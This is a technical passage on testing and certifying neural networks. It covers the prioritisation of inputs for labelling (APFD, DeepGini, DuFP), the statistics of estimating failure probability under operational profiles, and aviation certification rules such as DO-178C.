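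Guo and colleagues list three ways to label fewer inputs. *Prioritisation* ranks all the inputs, and people label them in that order until the money runs out. *Selection* picks a subset of a fixed size. *Minimisation* removes inputs that seem redundant. A tester can also use a ranking to make a selection, for example by taking the first 1,000 inputs. How well minimisation works depends on which property the smaller set has to preserve. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, 22 digits reached the same neuron coverage as all 10,000, so a tester who wanted only to preserve coverage could discard almost the whole test set.

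### Scoring a ranking

The usual score for a ranking is the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), which comes from ordinary software testing. If a model misclassifies k of n inputs, and these stand at positions o₁ … oₖ in the ranking, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n).

Suppose a model misclassifies two of ten inputs. If the ranking puts them first and third, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. The best possible ranking scores 0.90, the worst scores 0.10, and a random order scores 0.5 on average.

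If the model gets k of n inputs wrong, the highest possible APFD is 1 − k/(2n), which falls as the model makes more errors. When half the inputs are wrong, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.75. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale APFD so that a perfect ranking always scores 1, but many later studies do not.

### DeepGini

DeepGini ranks inputs by how undecided the model seems to be. Most classifiers end with a *softmax* step, which turns their outputs into class probabilities p₁ … p_N that add up to 1. The DeepGini score of an input is

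1 − (p₁² + … + p_N²),

which is the chance that two labels drawn at random with these probabilities differ. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) score 0.5, and probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) score 0.18. The tester runs every input through the model, computes the scores and starts labelling at the top. This takes neither activations nor training data.

Testers can also rank inputs by older measures of uncertainty that use the same probabilities: the highest probability (lowest first), the gap between the top two (smallest first), or entropy, a measure of spread from information theory. With two classes, all of these give the same order as DeepGini, because each depends only on the larger probability. With three classes, the orders can differ. Suppose input A has probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and input B has (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Their DeepGini scores are 0.5 and 0.625, so B comes first. Ranking by the gap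 puts A first, and ranking by the highest probability gives a tie.

On MNIST with the LeNet-5 network, DeepGini had a rescaled APFD of 0.984, while rankings by neuron coverage and surprise coverage had between 0.023 and 0.658. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, and k-multisection coverage took more than nine hours. Coverage ranks inputs badly partly because once the first few images reach the maximum coverage, the rest can't add any, so their order is arbitrary. But an arbitrary order should score about 0.5, so the 0.023 for top-k coverage is hard to explain.

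### Simple scores are hard to beat

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison using their own code, with 39 ranking methods and 32,200 trained models. In their results, top-k coverage scored 49.75% on MNIST, about what an arbitrary order would be expected to score.

They also changed the test data. Feng and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into some of their test sets, which Weiss and Tonella think gave DeepGini an unfair advantage. Many attacks alter an image just enough to make a wrong class the most probable. The right class keeps a high probability, so the model's output looks uncertain and DeepGini finds the error easily. Weiss and Tonella instead added corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures and misspelt film reviews. Each cell in the table gives the APFD in percent for the ordinary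 test set, then for the set with corrupted inputs added. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and IMDb of film reviews.

| Ranked by | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Highest probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
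| Neuron coverage | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |

DeepGini beat coverage and surprise, as Feng and colleagues had found, but it was not significantly better than using the highest probability, which every classifier already outputs. On the film reviews, neuron coverage did so badly that reversing its ranking would have scored 73.5%, the same as DeepGini, but a tester without labels could not have known to reverse it.

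Methods published since then have made modest gains at best. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 existing methods in 18 settings. The simple uncertainty scores and two attempts to correct them had average ranks between 5.8 and 8.3. The more elaborate methods, most of which need extra data or computation, averaged between 5.8 and 10.7.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, did find an improvement over DeepGini. They save copies of the network during training and prioritize inputs whose predicted probabilities vary most between copies, or whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities. Their score is the area under the curve of errors found, divided by the area for a perfect ranking. Over 14 combinations of dataset and network, their method averaged 0.909 and DeepGini averaged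 0.883. The method needs the saved copies, which a tester who receives only the finished model will not have.

### Surprise, diversity and small budgets

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to selecting inputs by uncertainty. It compared 15 selection methods with budgets of 50 to 200 labels, in 22 settings with classifiers of digits, Android apps and film reviews. On average, 125 labels revealed 105 errors with distance-based surprise, 59 with DeepGini, 16 with random selection, 16 with geometric diversity and 9 with neuron coverage.

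The result for surprise conflicts with the other studies. Weiss and Tonella scored the whole ranking, which could obscure an advantage for surprise among the top-ranked inputs. But Liu and colleagues also scored the first 500 inputs separately, and on film reviews surprise did no better than DeepGini there (0.492 against 0.496 on one network, 0.511 against 0.522 on the other). In one of Zhang and colleagues' settings, 123 of the 125 reviews selected by surprise were wrongly classified, although the model was right 87% of the time. Such a high hit rate without any labels needs independent replication before a tester relies on it.

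Results also depend on how a study uses surprise. Li and colleagues found that surprise methods did little better than a random order, but they ranked inputs by surprise coverage, which favours a spread of low and high values. Weiss and Tonella found that putting the most surprising inputs first often works better.

Diversity is a poor guide to individual errors because a varied set of inputs may consist mostly of easy ones. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing inputs for diversity alone revealed no more errors than choosing at random, which limits the practical value of the correlation between diversity and faults reported in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*.

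DeepGini cannot rank inputs for a network that outputs a steering angle, because such a network outputs no class probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' eight driving settings, neuron coverage found the most errors on average, 66 out of 125 compared with 38 for random selection. These figures are averages over several definitions of an error, from any deviation up to 25 degrees. This is one of the few results that favour neuron coverage, though all eight settings involve similar networks and road images.

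### Confident errors and unfamiliar data

Uncertainty scores don't help testers find errors that the model makes with high confidence. If a classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the DeepGini score is about 0.02, which puts the input near the end of the labelling order. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, it will misclassify about 100 of every 10,000 inputs that it classifies with 99% confidence. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) argues that testers should search for these errors explicitly, because they can have serious consequences and a random sample may miss them.

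A model's confidence is least reliable on data unlike its training data. Li and colleagues used ordinary, corrupted (for example, by noise or blur) and half-adversarial versions of each dataset. The table gives the APFD in percent for DeepGini and their own method, DuFP. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the last two datasets contain text.

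| Dataset | DeepGini: ordinary | DeepGini: corrupted | DeepGini: adversarial | DuFP: ordinary | DuFP: corrupted | DuFP: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 87.5 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 49.6 | 78.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| AG News | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
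| DBPedia | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

Part of each drop comes from the APFD itself, because its maximum falls as the model makes more errors. But a random order always averages 50%, so DeepGini was useless on three of the adversarial sets. Feng and colleagues had reported 0.991 with adversarial examples. The choice of attack probably explains the difference. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves the model with low confidence in its new answer. PGD, which Li and colleagues included, can continue past that point and leave the model confident in a wrong answer.

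DuFP tries to catch confident errors by comparing each input with the training data. It takes the activations of the network's second-to-last layer and estimates how densely the training examples of each class lie around the new input. From these densities it computes two scores:

- ambiguity, the probability of the strongest rival class divided by the probability of the predicted class;
- atypicality, 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.

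DuFP rescales each input's ambiguity and atypicality to lie between 0 and 1 and ranks inputs by a weighted average of the two. An image far from every class may have low ambiguity, because no other class fits it nearly as well as the predicted one, but its atypicality is high. DuFP had the best average percentage of faults detected (APFD) in 14 of the 18 settings, but most of its gains over DeepGini are small. It scored only 55.9% on corrupted clothing images, and on adversarial house-number images plain neuron coverage scored higher than DuFP, at 69.4%.

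Some confident errors also look typical. Suppose the annotators of the training data labelled electric scooters as bicycles. A network trained on this data will confidently classify a new scooter as a bicycle, and the nearest training examples will have the same wrong label. Neither uncertainty nor atypicality would rank that image highly, so a tester who labels only the top of the list will miss it. Spending part of the budget on a random sample gives the tester some chance of finding such errors, and the tester needs one anyway to estimate how often the model fails.

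### Many errors with one cause

A ranking can achieve a high APFD by finding the same problem repeatedly, because APFD counts every misclassified input as a separate fault. If a classifier fails on every image taken through a dirty lens, a tester may label 500 of these images and learn nothing after the first few.

Liu and colleagues therefore also count types of confusion, such as "cat labelled as dog". On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the first 500 inputs chosen by their method revealed 374 types, compared with 360 for DeepGini. By this count, choosing inputs by uncertainty does not keep finding the same error. But the number of types may not match the number of causes, because one cause can produce several types of confusion and different causes can produce the same type.

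Another approach, used in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, is to count each cluster of similar errors as one fault. Later work on test selection, including *DeepGD* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026), counts faults the same way. *DeepGD* combines uncertainty with diversity to find more distinct faults.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure and showed that one method can find many more errors than another but fewer clusters of errors. With a simple classifier of film reviews, selecting by surprise found an average of 123 errors in two clusters, while random selection found 21 errors in four. Averaged over all 22 classification settings, however, surprise found the most clusters, with 10.2 compared with 6.9 for DeepGini and 2.7 for random selection.

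To check whether clusters of errors correspond to causes, Zhang and colleagues repeated the retraining test from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. Retraining on most of one cluster raised accuracy on the rest of it by 67 to 87 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and accuracy on other clusters by 16 to 32 points. They did this for only three clusters per dataset. Their counts also contain at least one mistake, because in one Android setting they report an average of 0.25 errors but 4.25 clusters of errors for random selection.

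The number of clusters depends heavily on the procedure. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) measured how many known failure scenarios different procedures recovered in six case studies. With the same features and compression, K-means clustering recovered 4.2% of the scenarios on average, while DBSCAN, another clustering algorithm, recovered 76.7%. DBSCAN, which Zhang and colleagues also used, treats isolated points as noise, so an error unlike any other may not be counted as a fault, even if it is the most dangerous one in the set.

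Clusters are more useful when engineers look at the images in them. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes clusters of errors made by a network that detects gaze direction. In two clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in two others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network had not been trained on. The network gave several different wrong answers for these images, so counting each type of confusion would have split them into separate faults. An engineer could recognise the common cause from the images and collect the missing data.

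## Estimating how often the system will fail

Testers who start by labeling the most suspicious inputs find errors that help developers improve the model. They cannot use the number of errors to estimate how often the model will fail in use, because they chose inputs that looked likely to fail.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for inputs that cause errors, from *operational testing*, which estimates how often a finished model errs on data from the place where people will use it. Operational testing depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet. If Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, the failure probability is

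p = Σ Op(x) × fail(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. One failure on a common input can outweigh thousands on inputs that almost never occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that tools which search for adversarial examples without regard to the profile are likely to waste their budget on unrealistic or very rare ones.

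### How many tests without a failure

If a tester draws inputs independently from the profile, a system with failure probability p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

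| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

Classifying all 10,000 MNIST test images correctly would show only that a model's failure probability is below about 1 in 3,300, and only for users whose handwritten digits resemble those in MNIST.

A single failure raises the number of tests required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 47,000 tests for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developer retrains the model to remove that failure, the test count starts again from zero.

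The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but neighbouring pictures are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. Software that fails too often can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

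### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of running t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

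Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote this rate as the most familiar requirement for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, although the requirement excluded software faults. They point out that it isn't absurd, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

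In the same year, Butler and Finelli did this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could predict a low failure rate from the progress of debugging. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as six bugs were removed. They extended that trend and calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where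 almost twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining bugs take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

Running tests faster than real time helps only systems that handle inputs infrequently. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that handles one input a day could be shown to meet their target after 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per test. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has far more chances to fail in each hour.

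A trained network can classify many images in parallel, so computing time is less of an obstacle than getting independent, labelled images. If a network classifies ten images a second and every wrong answer makes the system fail, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour allows an error on about one image in 36 trillion. Showing this would take roughly 108 trillion labelled images. A system that tolerates single errors can use a much less accurate network, but then somebody has to show how errors combine to make the system fail.

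Multiplying the failure rates of two redundant networks can underestimate how often they fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for any program, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too, even if separate teams built them. Two networks that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together on only one in 100 million if their failures were independent, but measuring the joint failure rate directly would take 300 million tests.

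### Adding evidence from before the tests

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators do not rely on testing alone, so an assessor could reasonably count other evidence too. The assessor can do this with Bayesian statistics by stating a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates based on what is known before the tests, and then updating it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens with a prior that represents almost complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

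t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An assessor must observe a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of running for another billion. A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but it has to be very strong. If the assessor can test for only 1,000 hours, they must essentially believe already that the system will probably run for a million in order to conclude that it will.

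A good record with earlier products does not justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

Later work makes the prior less arbitrary. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that an assessor's evidence may support only a few statements about the prior, not a full distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the worst result from all the priors that fit those statements.

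An example shows how much this can save. An assessor is 90% sure, from evidence about the design, that a system's failure probability is at most one in a million, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The claim to support is that it is no more than 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% lies just above 1 in 10,000, where tests without failure do least to rule it out. After n such tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

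0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 tests, a quarter of the 30,000 needed without a prior. The two 95% figures differ slightly in meaning, since only the Bayesian one is a probability that the claim is true. If the assessor scales the claim and the prior belief down to a rate of one in a billion per hour, the same argument still requires about 750 million hours of testing.

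*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles, combining road-test results with evidence from design and verification. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the mathematics to a more practical measure, the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a given number of future uses.

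These methods avoid overstating weak evidence, but they do not provide the 90%. For hand-written software, that figure might come from a simple design, a proof or years of service with a nearly identical product. A newly trained network has no readable design, and the coverage scores from generic methods have no established relation to its failure probability.

### Favouring likely failures without bias

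When a model is accurate, a tester who labels a random sample of its inputs spends nearly all the money on inputs the model gets right. In one experiment, a digit classifier was 99.05% accurate, but 18 of 30 small random samples contained no errors and so gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Statisticians have long had a remedy. The tester picks likely failures more often and gives each one less weight. For a pool of N unlabelled inputs and n draws, the Hansen-Hurwitz formula estimates the failure probability as

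(1 / (n × N)) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the model gets the drawn input wrong and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing that input on a single draw. The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages to the true value, provided that every input the model gets wrong has some chance of selection.

Take a pool of 10,000 images in which a model is unsure about 1,000. It misclassifies 300 of those and 90 of the other 9,000, so its true error rate is 3.9%. For each of 200 labels, the tester flips a coin to choose one of the two groups and then picks an image from it at random. Each unsure image has a 1 in 2,000 chance on every draw, and each of the others has 1 in 18,000. On average, the tester finds 30 errors among the unsure images and one among the rest, which gives

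(30 × 2,000 + 1 × 18,000) / (200 × 10,000) = 3.9%.

A simple random sample of 200 would contain about eight errors instead of 31. Its estimate would be less precise, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points rather than 1.0.

The weakness of this kind of sampling is that errors in the confident group carry large weights, so they can distort the estimate the most. Each one moves the estimate by 0.9 points, so finding three by chance instead of one would raise it to 5.7%. The sampling works better when the model's uncertainty more reliably predicts its errors.

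### What testers save in labels

Li and colleagues applied operational testing to neural networks with two sampling methods. The simpler one divides inputs into three groups by the model's confidence and labels more from the uncertain groups. For digit classifiers trained on correct data, it needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. When the researchers swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, such as 8 and 0, it needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. A model that has learned something false is confident about it, so the method is least efficient for the faulty models that testers most need to detect.

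Their preferred method, cross-entropy sampling, uses the activations in the last hidden layer. It splits each neuron's range into 20 sections, as k-multisection coverage does, but it tries to choose a sample whose activations are spread across the sections in the same proportions as the whole pool's, rather than reach each section once. In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, it needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling. The 71% was for the most accurate network.

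*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a tool designed to estimate the failure rate and find errors using the same labelled inputs. DeepEST picks its first input at random. After that, it makes 80% of its choices using signs that the model may be wrong, such as low confidence or high surprise, and the rest at random. It then weights the results to correct for the inputs' unequal chances of being chosen. The abstract reports 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing methods find, but that range applies to the two digit classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the best version found 131 errors among 200 labelled inputs, compared with 57 for random sampling.

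Finding more errors did not always improve the estimate. On all five networks, the version guided by confidence found the most errors but gave less precise estimates than random sampling. On one network, its mean squared error was seven times that of random sampling. A version that combined confidence with surprise was more precise than random sampling on three networks and less precise on two.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger comparison by the same researchers, weakens the claims for both earlier methods. It compares eight sampling methods on nine classifiers and two steering networks. The table gives the average number of model errors among 200 labelled inputs. Methods that need a guide for choosing inputs use the model's confidence. The last row shows one of the paper's new methods, which picks each input with probability proportional to the model's lack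 of confidence and applies the Hansen-Hurwitz formula.

| Sampling method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |
| Proportional to lack of confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |

Most of the eight methods estimated accuracy about as well as simple random sampling, but DeepEST and one other method were clearly worse. The other method chooses a group of inputs and then an input within it, much as in the coin example. The model's confident errors sometimes made this method's estimates so inaccurate that in three cases it did better with 50 labels than with 800. Cross-entropy sampling was no better than random sampling on the digits and worse on CIFAR-100, so the comparison did not reproduce Li and colleagues' finding that it halves the number of labels needed.

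Weighted sampling is therefore useful mainly because it finds more errors to learn from, with little or no loss of precision. It does not make very low failure rates practical to estimate. The classifiers in *DeepSample* were between 57% and 95% accurate, and weighted sampling reduced the number of labels needed by at most a factor of five. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in a million takes 10,000 times as many tests as estimating a rate of 1 in 100.

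### Adding up small regions of the input space

Each test in these methods tells the tester about one input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, try to learn about its surroundings as well. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate the failure probability as

p = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of cell i that the model misclassifies. With three cells that have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and error rates of 0, 1% and 20%, the result is 2.2%. An average that ignored the profile would give 7%.

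The method has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between training examples with different labels, and make the cells small enough that each should contain only one class.
2. Estimate the profile by placing a smooth bump of probability on every available data point and adding the bumps up.
3. Run the model on random points in each cell and count how many it gets wrong. If the cell contains labelled data, that data determines the right answer. If it is empty, the model's own majority answer counts as right.
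4. Add up the cells and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimated a failure probability of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. That bound may be too low, because it matches their formula only if the column they label as variance holds the standard deviation. If the label is correct, the bound should be about 0.88%.

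The estimate may also be too low, because the same model misclassified 1.8% of its test points. On a second set of points, the estimate was 0.8% and the test error was 8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' robustness, but the third step could also explain it. If a model is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer is wrong too, and the method records no errors there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the majority vote is a strong assumption where a model does very badly.

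The longer version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), lists seven assumptions. Besides the one about empty cells, the most important are that the data follows the operational profile, that each cell has a single right answer, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. The paper acknowledges that independence is hard to justify and that the data may well not follow the operational profile, because developers usually collect similar amounts of training data for each class.

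The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image into just two parts gives about 10²³⁶ cells, and the dataset's 70,000 images can occupy at most 70,000 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder to compress the images to 8 variables for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and examined only the most probable cells. Even so, examining the 170,000 cells for MNIST would take about 20 hours at the reported speed. The estimates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, well above the test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. They had no upper bounds. This time the method may be too pessimistic, because it counts errors on artificially altered images that a camera might never produce.

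Leaving cells out also limits what the method can prove. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and assuming the worst about the rest. That assumption alone adds one percentage point to the estimated failure probability, which is 100 times a target of 1 in 10,000. The method in the longer paper instead samples small regions around existing data points, so it misses conditions that are absent from the data.

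The paper tests the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. For the underwater vehicle, the paper first traces how a misclassified object could lead to a collision, to work out how reliable the classifier must be. This step requires knowledge of the vehicle and its mission that is not in the model or its data.

### Where the profile comes from

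The distribution of images in a benchmark such as MNIST or ImageNet depends on how its makers collected them. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, but a clinic that scans handwritten doses may see far more zeros and fives than sevens. A classifier's error rate at the clinic could therefore be higher or lower than its error rate on MNIST, depending on which digits it tends to misread.

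The difference can be large even when the model and its weaknesses stay the same. If a driving network fails on 5% of snowy night scenes and 0.1% of all others, its failure probability depends on where people drive:

| Share of snowy night scenes | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.59% |

A manufacturer that tested in the first location and sold cars in the second would underestimate the failure probability almost sixfold. More tests in the first location would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

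If the tester knows both profiles, they can correct for the difference by weighting the test results. Each snowy night scene from the first place would count about 100 times, because such scenes are 100 times as common in the second. But 30,000 tests in the first place include only about 30 snowy nights, with one or two failures among them, so the corrected estimate would be very uncertain. If the first place has no snow, the tester has no snowy night results to reweight.

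Accuracy can change even when the task stays the same. When Li and colleagues lowered the resolution of ImageNet photographs, as a cheaper camera might, the accuracy of the network VGG-19 fell from 72.7% to 63.3%. Guerriero and colleagues cite a finding by Recht and colleagues that networks score lower on previously unseen data than in their published results, by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet. A discrepancy of even one percentage point would make a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 meaningless, because it is 100 times as large as that rate.

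Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the differences that matter. Researchers still study the fidelity of operational data, as in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

Collecting a profile takes less work than testing against it, because the inputs need no labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the profile from records of earlier products, simulations and expert judgement, then updating it while the system runs and watching for sudden changes. An operator can use this monitoring to tell when an old estimate no longer applies, but needs new labelled tests to estimate the new failure probability.

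## What certification rules ask of tests

Aviation authorities require evidence that developers wrote down what the software must do, built it to match, and looked for anything extra. They do not require a measured failure rate, because nobody can show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Tests provide much of the required evidence, but the rules restrict what tests can be based on and what coverage can be used for. Most research on testing neural networks differs from the rules on both points.

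### Tests from requirements

The main document for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) cites it as the classic example of a standard written by an international committee and accepted by both the American and European authorities. A safety assessment gives each piece of software an *assurance level*, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how thoroughly the tests must cover the code.

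| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | Statements |
| D | Minor | None |

Software whose failure has no effect on safety is level E, and DO-178C sets no objectives for it.

Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They derive low-level requirements from these, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. Testers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code.

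*Coverage analysis* follows in two steps, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). The first checks that the tests cover every requirement. The second finds code that those tests did not execute, which may contain an unintended function or indicate a missing test or requirement.

Aviation's rules require developers to account for code that their tests never execute. For example, the program that brakes if there is an obstacle and the car is moving might also contain a maintenance mode, left in by a programmer, that disables the brakes when a technician sets a flag. If no requirement mentions this mode, no test enters it, and the coverage report lists its lines as unexecuted. When a requirement calls for unexecuted code, the tester adds the missing test. If the code is needed but has no requirement, someone writes one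 and others review it. If the code is not needed, the developer removes it. Code that is deliberately switched off in this version may stay if the developer shows that it cannot run by accident.

A tester who sets the flag just to run the lines and report 100% coverage defeats the purpose, because the maintenance mode is still in the car. Coverage-guided tools for neural networks do much the same when they activate a neuron and nobody asks what it is for.

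### Why neurons cannot replace lines of code

Structural coverage can expose unintended functions because developers can trace code to requirements. The 2022 analysis concludes that the requirements coverage objective is unachievable for a trained model, because nobody can show that tests cover the requirements the model expresses. It also concludes that structural coverage of the code that runs the model is achievable, since one input may be enough, but reveals little about the model's behaviour.

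*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reviews the level C objectives and finds no relevant metric for how well tests cover a network's low-level requirements. Ordinary methods still work for checking how the network's software exchanges data and control with other components. Neither low-level requirements coverage nor statement coverage applies at level D, so the missing metric is a problem only from level C upwards.

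Neuron coverage looks like a natural replacement, but it can reach 100% while an unintended function goes unnoticed. Suppose two sensors give readings x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a network must raise a warning whenever they differ by more than 0.5. Take the three neurons from the earlier example and suppose that training has combined them as

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃,

with a warning if y is above 0.5. The first two terms add up to the difference between the readings, which is all the requirement needs. The third reduces y when both readings are high.

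| Input | Difference | y | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Yes | Correct |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes | Correct |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | No | Correct |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 | No | Wrong |

The first three tests pass and activate every neuron. Each neuron also outputs zero in at least one of them. But on the fourth input, h₃ suppresses a required warning. A tester who stopped at full neuron coverage would have had no reason to try that input.

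Tests can also execute a line of ordinary code without revealing a wrong term in it. DO-178C therefore also requires reviews, and a reviewer comparing the formula with its requirement would ask why it subtracts h₃. In a network with millions of weights, no requirement specifies the value of any one weight, so a reviewer has nothing to compare the weights with.

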